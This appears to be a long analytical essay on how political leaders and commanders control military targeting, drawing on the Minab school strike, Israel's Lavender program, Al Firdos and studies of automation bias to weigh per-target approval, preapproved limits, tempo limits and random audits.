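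A government can slow its planned strikes on a weaker enemy without the enemy's agreement, because it has time to wait. Against an equal, it would probably slow only strikes on targets that can't move, and agree the interval between strikes with its allies. It would also have to decide whether to announce the limit. An enemy that knows about the limit may be less likely to mistake a burst of strikes for the start of something larger, but it will also know how long it has to evacuate a target.

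## Whether a fast human approval is still a judgement

The five views disagree first about the value of a quick approval. If an officer or minister who approves a target in a few seconds adds nothing to the software's recommendation, that person has control in form only. This would most weaken the case for per-target approval. It would weaken the case for leaving targets to commanders nearly as much, since Huntington's argument for trusting officers assumes that they use their skill. Approving classes of target or setting limits on machines would look better by comparison, because leaders make those decisions in advance, before anyone is in a hurry. Supporters of a tempo limit would say that the mistake was to let targeting move so fast.

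### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school adjoined a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Video from that day shows a Tomahawk missile striking the base, and Just Security notes that only the United States is known to have used Tomahawks in this war.

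Counts of the dead vary. Iranian officials said at least 156 people died, including 120 children and 26 teachers (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). In a letter, 25 American senators said at least 175 died (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 children and 14 adults. A separate UN communication gave 168 as the minimum for all the dead, so the figure of 168 children may be a total that somebody mistook for a count of children.

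The building had once been part of the base. Satellite pictures show that it gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016 and had an outdoor play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The UN mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that American forces carried out the strike, and it concluded that they had not done everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026). It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes (Reuters, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026). The mission called the strike a war crime and the failure to check reckless, which is worse than negligent.

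The mission worked from satellite images, video, expert advice and dozens of interviews. Iran refused it free access, and American officials never answered its requests for a meeting. Its evidence about what the missiles hit is therefore much better than its evidence about what American officers knew beforehand. Reuters reports that the mission also found that the Americans acted on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site. The CNN and Axios accounts of the same findings don't mention this intelligence, and the claim fits poorly with other reports that the school was taken from an old list of buildings.

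American officials have said little on the record. Admiral Cooper told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. President Trump said in June that nobody had done it on purpose. A State Department official told CNN that the administration did not find the UN report credible.

### What officials told reporters about the approval

Almost everything known about how the school got onto the strike list comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. According to press reports that the senators repeated in their letter, an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the database staffs draw targets from. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database.

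CNN's Zachary Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the database's warnings about severely outdated intelligence and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. According to an earlier CNN report, relayed by the Turkish site Harici, a target needed a senior officer's approval to join a strike list.

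Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the military's internal review, put more of the blame on some of Cooper's staff trusting Maven's recommendations too much. In their account, which EconoTimes summarises, military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as one of the sites for the first day. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars.

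Both accounts could be true, since striking the building was easiest whether an officer was ignoring a warning or accepting a recommendation. Both come from people who may have been protecting their own part of the organisation, but the accounts agree that the record was wrong and that people approved the target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held Cooper's job, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call. He is probably right, but that person could have made it without exercising any judgement.

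A slower approval might not have saved the school. Maven's recommendation followed from a record that identified the building as naval, and an officer who spent an hour reading that record would have reached the same conclusion, much as reviewers of the Chinese embassy strike had concluded that the target was an arms-supply headquarters. The officer might have noticed the playground by spending five minutes on a recent satellite picture instead.

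Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm staff, the specialists most likely to ask for such a picture, did not assess the site before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. According to Congressman Jason Crow's office (*Crow, Warren Demand Answers on Dismantling of Civilian Protections by Defense Department*, 2026), the Pentagon's inspector general reported in July that the administration had defunded civilian-protection programmes that Congress had required. A full team would have had a very long list of targets to check before the first day and might also have missed the school, but finding schools next to military bases is an ordinary part of its work.

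The Pentagon has not published its official investigation. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck a school. The Pentagon opened a formal inquiry in March under a general from outside Cooper's command. The general submitted a first version in April, and Cooper's headquarters held on to it. By early July nobody had ordered the full review of imagery and intelligence that normally follows such a strike. One official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace this review and was taking so long because the failures went back years. According to WOKV, a Senate bill would block much of the travel money for Defense Secretary Hegseth's office until he hands over the findings.

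Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections. The Pentagon had not announced a date by 23 October, and it does not seem to have published anything since the vote. Common Dreams reported that more than 120 House Democrats had asked in March whether Maven identified the school as a target, and the public still has no official answer.

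### Twenty-second checks in Gaza

The best-known account of very short approvals comes from Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools for *'Lavender'* (2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. They described Lavender, a program that rated how closely each resident of Gaza resembled known members of armed groups. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

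According to these officers, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's suggestions by hand about two weeks into the war and found about 90 percent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, approved dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

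Officers mainly used those 20 seconds to check that the person was a man. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check catches some errors. If ten people in every 100 were wrongly marked and two of those ten were women, removing the two would cut the error rate from 10 percent to about 8. But the officers said Lavender also wrongly marked policemen, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, men who shared a militant's name, and people using a militant's old phone. Most of these are men, so an officer checking only for sex would have approved them.

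The Guardian published its own story from the same interviews. The Israeli military told the newspaper that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition and the military's own rules.

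Six anonymous officers can't show how every unit worked, and in some units the 20 seconds may have been the last step of a longer process. But the military's reply mostly describes what its rules required, while the officers described what they did. An army can require an independent examination and still give its officers too much work to carry one out. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the same list would take more than 6,000 hours, and the military would have had to find staff for that work in the weeks after 7 October, when officers also had permission to risk many more civilian lives in each strike.

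### Experiments on deference to machine advice

Psychologists call the habit of accepting a machine's advice too readily automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All the students had gauges that were always accurate, and half also had a computer aid that announced events. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students with the aid missed it 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for those without one. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the aid 65 percent of the time.

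Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested something closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, 558 people saw a rapid series of aerial pictures marked as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall how it had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

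These participants had seen each picture only briefly, and people who are unsure of their memory may be reasonable to listen to a second opinion. They were also volunteers with no training in the task. A targeting officer knows more, has a file to consult, and might resist bad advice better.

A 2025 trial with doctors casts some doubt on that hope. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and 75 minutes, or twelve and a half minutes a case. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They could consult ordinary medical references and a language model's advice, which they were free to ignore. Half received sound advice on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9 percent and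 the second 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

Twelve and a half minutes is longer than a review panel would have at ten minutes a target. These doctors had professional training, a warning about AI's faults and access to other sources, yet bad advice still reduced their accuracy substantially. The trial was small and diagnosis differs from targeting, but the result makes it doubtful that a few more minutes alone would turn an approval into a judgement.

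The effort of disagreeing also matters. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Jacob Beck and colleagues, randomly varied the working conditions of 2,784 people who were checking an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct every error they reported engaged less with the work and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting a suggestion let them move on. An officer who can approve a target with a click, but has to write a paragraph to reject one, is in much the same position. The study also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors than people who liked it.

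In all of these experiments, the researchers planted far more errors than a useful targeting program would make. That probably exaggerates how much harm deference does on an average day, since agreeing with a program that is right 99 times in 100 is usually correct. It may also make errors look easier to catch than they are, because someone who has seen 99 sound recommendations in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one.

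### What an approver needs

A high refusal rate doesn't prove that an approver is exercising judgement. Suppose a staff proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are mistakes, such as a school listed as a barracks. The figures below are invented to illustrate how much the approver's decisions depend on the information available to them.

| What the approver does | Mistakes refused | Sound targets refused | Mistakes struck | Mistakes as a share of strikes |
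|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5 percent |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 5 | 95 | 45 | 5 percent |
| Reads the file closely, when half the mistakes show in it | 25 | 10 | 25 | 2.6 percent |
| Compares the file with a new picture | 40 | 10 | 10 | 1.1 percent |

The approver who refuses at random turns down 100 targets, the most in the table, but each strike that goes ahead is as dangerous as before. The approver with a new picture refuses only 50 and removes most of the mistakes.

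An approval counts as a judgement only if the approver has some information that didn't come from whoever, or whatever, proposed the target, such as a new photograph, a second source, or a call to somebody who knows the town. Adding more approvers is a poor substitute, because they may all be reading the same wrong database. Two people who each miss 40 percent of mistakes will together miss 16 percent if their errors are unrelated, but still 40 percent if they both miss the same ones.

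Using this information takes time, but four desks working around the clock could spend five minutes examining a new picture of each of 1,000 targets in a single day. Twenty seconds allows little more than the kind of check that the officers in Gaza described. Beyond a few minutes, extra time helps only if the approver has something new to examine.

The approver also has to be able to say no. A formal right to refuse does little for an officer whose superiors count targets, or who has just been told to fill a list by a certain date. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, somebody had a clear reason to hold the target back but approved it because holding it back was inconvenient. Officers also notice what happens to colleagues who deliver bad news. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency found that American strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities as completely as Trump had claimed.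 The finding reached the press and angered the White House, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. One of CNN's sources thought that nobody had ordered the full review at Minab for fear of repeating that episode.

### Whether a minister would have these more often than an officer

A minister would usually have more time for each target than a busy officer if staffs referred only a few to the minister. But an officer who had equally few targets to review would have just as much time for each.

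Whether a minister has the information to catch a bad target depends on what is wrong with it. A minister may know of a political danger that isn't in the file, but usually knows less than an officer about whether a building is what the file calls it, and sees a summary that several people have shortened. Ministers may also be more likely than officers to accept a confident AI recommendation. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little, as many ministers probably do, relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

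A minister is much freer than an officer to refuse a target. Nobody can dismiss a president for turning one down, and a defence minister who does so risks an argument rather than a court martial. But a leader who has promised a quick victory may be less willing than a general to hear doubts. In the Iran war, some officers urged more restraint than Hegseth did.

If the Minab file had gone to the White House as it stood, the president would most likely have approved it too. It might have worked better to require a minister's consent before commanders could bypass a warning about old intelligence. An officer would then have had to explain why the staff couldn't take a new satellite picture first, which a minister could ask about without knowing anything about satellites.

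The number of such warnings on the first day's list isn't public. If there were five, a minister could have dealt with them in an hour. If there were 500, no minister could have gone through them one at a time, but a minister who knew the number would have known that the list wasn't ready. An officer ordered to supply targets by 28 February can't do much about that except work faster or ignore the warnings, but the president could have moved the date.

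## Whether limits fixed in advance survive surprise, and how leaders would know

Leaders who approve a class of targets, a casualty threshold or limits on autonomy in advance assume that they can write down what matters to them before they know what will happen, and that they will find out if a strike breaks the limits. Leaving targets to a commander depends on the same assumptions, though less formally. People who want leaders to approve each target doubt both assumptions.

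### What the planners knew about Al Firdos

The bombing of the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad on 13 February 1991 is a good test of the first assumption, because planners had been thinking about such bunkers for more than two months. *On Target* (Davis 2002), an official Air Force history, traces how Al Firdos reached the attack plan. By early December 1990 the planners had listed some of the city's shelters as command bunkers, and the names were on the backup slides for a briefing that month to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and General Colin Powell. In January David Deptula brought to Saudi Arabia photographs that showed the bunkers scattered across Baghdad, close to where people lived.

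At the end of January, an Air Force planning group in Washington called Checkmate suggested striking the bunkers. But somebody there added a note for Deptula, "Unable to validate military interests at this time," and asked him to wait until they knew more about how the Iraqis used them. He waited, and on 8 February Checkmate passed on information that the Iraqis had begun using Al Firdos as a communications centre. The planners debated whether to hit it and decided to do so. On or after the afternoon of 11 February, somebody wrote Al Firdos into the plan by hand.

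So the planners kept to a sensible limit. They held off until they had evidence that the Iraqi military was using the building, but that evidence didn't show who else was using it.

The two sides never agreed on what the building was. *An Analysis of the Al Firdos Bunker Strike* (West, 2020), a US Army officer's monograph, lists the American evidence, which included a camouflaged roof, barbed wire, armed guards and communications equipment shielded against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear blast. Reporters at the site saw no military equipment. An engineer from the Swedish firm that built the bunkers said each had a civilian shelter on the top floor and a communications centre underneath, which would make both sides partly right. Estimates of the dead range from about 200 to more than 400.

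By then most people in Baghdad had learned they were fairly safe at home. An intelligence officer who had worked with the planners suggested to Davis that well-connected families went to the bunker because it had its own power and water, while the rest of the city had no electricity. If he was right, the bombing campaign had helped fill the building with civilians, and a description written in December would have been out of date by February.

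Still, the planners knew enough to write a better condition. Human Rights Watch's *The Means and Methods of Attack* reports that the Pentagon admitted knowing the building was originally a civilian shelter, and criticises the lack of any warning to civilians. The planners could have required somebody to watch any former shelter for a night or two before a strike, without foreseeing anything about this one.

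### Rules about the previous accident

American leaders were already nervous about bombing Baghdad, but mainly about hitting its bridges. *Baghdad* (Arkin, 1997) reports that after a deadly attack on a bridge in the southern city of Nasiriyah on 4 February, Powell told General Norman Schwarzkopf that bombing bridges in the capital wasn't worth the risk. The two generals took the bridges off the plan for the night of 8 February. The next night aircraft hit two of them because planners had forgotten to remove the bridges from the list of secondary targets, which crews could attack if they couldn't attack their main ones.

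Schwarzkopf then ordered that nobody bomb a bridge in Baghdad without his approval. On the evening of 12 February he extended the order to every target in the city, but too late to stop that night's missions, which included the bombing of Al Firdos before dawn.

The leaders' political worry had led them to make a rule about bridges, but the next disaster happened in a bunker. According to General Short, NATO's leaders restricted the bombing of bridges in 1999 only after a strike on one had killed civilians. Rules of this kind prevent the same disaster from happening again but do little to prevent a different one.

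A decision to be more careful can send the enemy an unintended message. After Al Firdos, Washington insisted on approving all targets in Baghdad, and for more than a week stealth aircraft hit only one leadership target in all of Iraq. On 15 February Iraq offered to discuss withdrawing from Kuwait, on conditions that President Bush rejected. Davis thinks the Iraqis may have taken the lull in the bombing as a response to their offer, when the Americans were only trying to avoid killing more civilians.

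### Five failures under five arrangements

The table gives judgements on whether each arrangement would plausibly have prevented the Al Firdos bombing and four other mistakes. Many of these judgements depend on how well the rule was written. The bridge in the table is the railway bridge near Leskovac, where two bombs hit a passing train.

| Case | Per-target approval | Commander's authority | Preapproved class | Autonomy envelope | Tempo limit |
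|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Firdos | Perhaps. A leader might have refused a bunker among homes | Perhaps. Schwarzkopf's order came hours too late | Yes, if the rule required staff to watch former shelters at night | No. A person would still have decided on the building | Perhaps. A 48-hour wait would have brought it under Schwarzkopf's order |
| Chinese embassy | No. Reviewers had the same wrong location | No, for the same reason | No, unless the rule required a separate check of the address | No. A person would still have decided, using the same map | No. The CIA had proposed it weeks earlier |
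| Railway bridge | No. Leaders couldn't have known about the train | Perhaps. An order to look again might have stopped the second bomb | Perhaps, with the same order written in advance | Perhaps. An abort rule might have stopped the second bomb | No. The train appeared just before impact |
| Patriot shootdowns | No. The crews had a minute or less | Perhaps, with better communications and training | Perhaps, if the class covered only missiles Iraq had | Perhaps, with narrower criteria for the Tornado | No. An incoming missile won't wait |
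| Minab school | Unlikely, unless a minister had to approve bypassed warnings | It should have. A new picture would probably have shown a school | Yes, if software blocked strikes based on old files | No. A person would still have decided on the building | Only if staff used the time to take a new picture |

Preapproved classes of targets come out best, but the right condition is easy to write after an accident. The Minab entry is the most convincing because a limit on the age of intelligence is a general rule that someone could have written without imagining a strike on a school. Leaders can't list every kind of building that might turn out to hold civilians, so rules about how recent the evidence must be and how many independent sources it needs probably survive surprises better than lists of forbidden places.

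The autonomy envelope does badly because, although it can stop a machine from attacking a building unasked, the decision then goes to a person, who may have the wrong map.

The table is also biased against per-target approval, because all five cases are strikes that went ahead. Histories rarely record the strikes that ministers refused. According to Marc Garlasco, the former Pentagon targeting chief, American leaders refused in 2003 to approve a strike on the Al-Rasheed hotel in Baghdad. If forces had bombed the hotel with foreign journalists inside, the strike would probably be as well known as the one on Al Firdos.

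### Wrong facts and misjudged consequences

In the cases of the Chinese embassy, the school and the Patriot shootdowns, a person or software had misidentified the target. Political leaders are rarely better placed than the staff to catch such errors. At Leskovac, the file was correct, but a train arrived after the approval.

Misjudging the consequences of a strike is a different kind of mistake. Everything in the file may be true, but the people who approve the strike may still fail to foresee how an ally, an enemy or the public will react. A minister has a better chance of helping to prevent this kind of mistake.

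Al Firdos involved both kinds. The planners didn't know that civilians were inside, but they knew that the building was in a residential district and had once been a civilian shelter. The foreign press was in Baghdad, and so was Yevgeny Primakov, a Soviet envoy trying to arrange a ceasefire, who toured the ruins after the strike. A political leader might have asked what would happen if the intelligence was wrong, and whether to take that risk that week.

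It is hard to know whether anyone would have. Cheney and Powell had received slides naming the bunkers, but being named on a backup slide doesn't amount to a review. Powell's earlier decision to stop strikes on the bridges because of how they might look is better evidence. He would quite likely have examined a bunker among homes just as closely if somebody had shown him the file that week.

Leaders can write some political judgements into an authorization in advance, for example by having it lapse when a mediator arrives or a new country joins the war. But these conditions can't cover reactions that leaders haven't thought of, or secrets they won't share with the staff.

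### Feaver on monitoring and punishment

The second assumption was that leaders would learn of breaches. Huntington expected professional officers to obey because obedience was part of their profession. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, built a theory of civilian control around the problem of detecting breaches. His *Armed Servants* (2003) argued that obedience also depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish disobedience.

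Feaver took the idea from economists' work on principals and agents. An employer (the principal) hires someone (the agent) who knows more about the job and whom the employer can't watch all day. In Feaver's terms, officers who do what civilians want are "working", and those who don't are "shirking". *Agency Theory*, an article published by the South African organisation ACCORD about Feaver's book, explains that a force can pursue a goal energetically and still be shirking if civilians wanted something else. A staff that stretches "military leadership" to include a banker would be shirking in this way.

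Civilian leaders may catch a general shirking and do nothing, so Feaver dropped economists' usual assumption that an employer who discovers shirking will automatically punish it. If leaders discover one breach in ten and punish half of those, an officer who breaks a limit has a 5 percent chance of punishment. If they never punish anyone, the chance is zero however many breaches they discover.

Approving each target is a very intrusive way to monitor a commander, and fast targeting makes it very burdensome. Feaver's theory predicts that leaders will then monitor less intrusively, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*. The change between Kosovo and the Iran campaign fits this prediction, although Trump's preference for giving commanders more freedom would also explain it. If leaders no longer check strikes beforehand, Feaver's theory implies that they must check some afterwards,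 and that officers must believe they will face consequences for a bad result.

The theory works less well for honest mistakes. The planners of the Al Firdos strike seem to have believed they were doing what their leaders wanted, so fear of punishment would not have changed their decision. Punishing such mistakes may only teach officers to stop reporting them. The theory does cover careless work, because Feaver's civilians want competence and full effort as well as obedience. Punishment can't deter an armed drone, so it has to fall on the people who set the drone's limits or overstated its reliability.

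If commanders at Minab bypassed warnings about old intelligence against their leaders' wishes, they were shirking. But if the leaders had made clear that a full target list mattered more than the warnings, the commanders were working, and the leaders were at fault. "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong," Feaver writes. But leaders who set a reckless deadline are unlikely to punish anyone for meeting it, which is a good reason for someone outside the government to check as well.

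### What a random audit would find

In 1991 leaders learned about Al Firdos partly from television. Iraqi officials took foreign reporters to the site within hours. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Allied Bombing in Baghdad* (Fitzwater, 1991), the White House's response that day, cited press reports for the civilian casualties. Most strikes have no reporters nearby, and television can also mislead. Powell later asked whether air power had needed to "pound downtown Baghdad over a month into the war". By Arkin's count, only 330 bombs and missiles hit the city in 43 days, and none hit it on 18 of those days.

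A random audit would give leaders a more representative view. Suppose 1 percent of a large number of strikes breach the leaders' intent. If auditors check 50 strikes at random, the chance that all are sound is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 percent, so they have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one breach. If they check 300, that chance rises to about 95 percent.

| Share of strikes in breach | Chance of finding at least one in 50 checks | In 300 checks | In 1,000 checks |
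|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 92 percent | Over 99 percent | Over 99 percent |
| 1 percent | 39 percent | 95 percent | Over 99 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 5 percent | 26 percent | 63 percent |

If 1 percent of the strikes in a campaign of 13,000 breached the limits, there would be 130 breaches. Checking 300 strikes would find about three of them, enough for leaders to know they have a problem. If each check took four hours, five people could finish in six weeks. They could also start at once and check eight strikes a day, which would cover 56 in the first week and give them a 43 percent chance of finding a breach while there was still time to change the rules.

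These figures hold only if auditors recognise every breach they see. If they miss half, the chance that 300 checks will find at least one breach falls from 95 to about 78 percent. If they read only the file the commander read, they may miss nearly all the errors of fact. An auditor who relied on the old database would have recorded the Minab strike as a proper attack on a naval facility.

Random checks are also much better at finding repeated violations than single disasters. An audit of 300 of 13,000 strikes has only a 2.3 percent chance of including any particular one, such as the strike on the school. But if one headquarters breaks a limit 50 times, the audit has about a 69 percent chance of including at least one of those strikes. Leaders would therefore need a separate rule requiring someone to examine every strike that is credibly reported to have killed civilians, even if it is not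 in the sample.

### The records an audit needs

Auditors first need to know what the leaders intended. The authorization for Marland's air defences would be easy to audit, because each clause sets a condition that a strike either met or didn't. Hegseth's statement that commanders had "maximum authorities" gives auditors no standard for judging a strike, unless classified orders set out the limits.

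Auditors also need the file exactly as it stood when somebody approved the strike. Maven's single live file stops headquarters from working with old copies, but the system has to save a copy for auditors at each approval. The saved record should include the age and source of the intelligence, the casualty estimate, the software's recommendation and version, any warnings, and the name of whoever overrode them. It should also show late changes. The day after the Al Firdos strike, an American general told reporters that the top commander approved each day's targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Desert Storm*. Such an assurance means less if planners can change the list by hand afterwards.

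Finally, the auditors need evidence from outside the file, such as pictures from before and after the strike and reports from hospitals or journalists. They shouldn't work for the commander whose strikes they are checking.

Software can record each step automatically, so much of this could take less work than it did in 1991. AI may make it harder to approve strikes beforehand but easier to check them afterwards.

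### What legislatures learn

American law requires some reporting to Congress. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and explain the reasons, the legal authority and the expected scope and duration. The Pentagon must also notify the defence committees of certain lethal operations away from the main war zones, and a 2017 law required a yearly report on civilian casualties. None of these rules requires the Pentagon to show whether its strikes stayed within the limits that leaders had set.

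Congress can ask for more, but it may wait a long time. Two members of the House requested GAO's audit of the Kosovo air war. GAO staff interviewed more than 50 people who had helped lead the operation and published the results in July 2001, two years after the war ended. They studied departures from military doctrine and didn't test a sample of strikes against the limits leaders had set.

After Minab, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked the Pentagon for unclassified findings within a week and a plan to prevent another such strike. An official replied that the investigation was continuing (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Reuters had reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry found American forces were likely responsible. On 24 June President Trump still said, "I don't think it was us." Either the finding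 had not reached him or he didn't accept it, and both possibilities are worrying for a system that depends on leaders learning from breaches.

Regular audits would let a congressional committee ask for findings without waiting for a scandal. Each month, it could receive a classified report on how many strikes the auditors had checked, which limits had been broken, and what the Pentagon had done about the breaches. Lawmakers would also have to see the orders that set the limits. The senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee said the administration had not shown lawmakers those orders for the Iran campaign.

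### Why an audit comes too late for an escalation

An audit may make the next thousand strikes safer by leading to a tighter threshold, a corrected database or a general's dismissal, but it can't undo a strike that has already changed the war. By the day after the Al Firdos bombing, demonstrators in Jordan were shouting "Death to America". A foreign government may decide on the night of a strike how to respond.

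Leaders who rely on audits accept that some breaches will happen before anyone notices. That may be reasonable for radars in open country, where a 1 percent breach rate might mean a few strikes based on pictures that were a day too old. It makes little sense for a target where a single breach could bring another country into the war, because that country would already be fighting by the time an audit explained how the strike got through.
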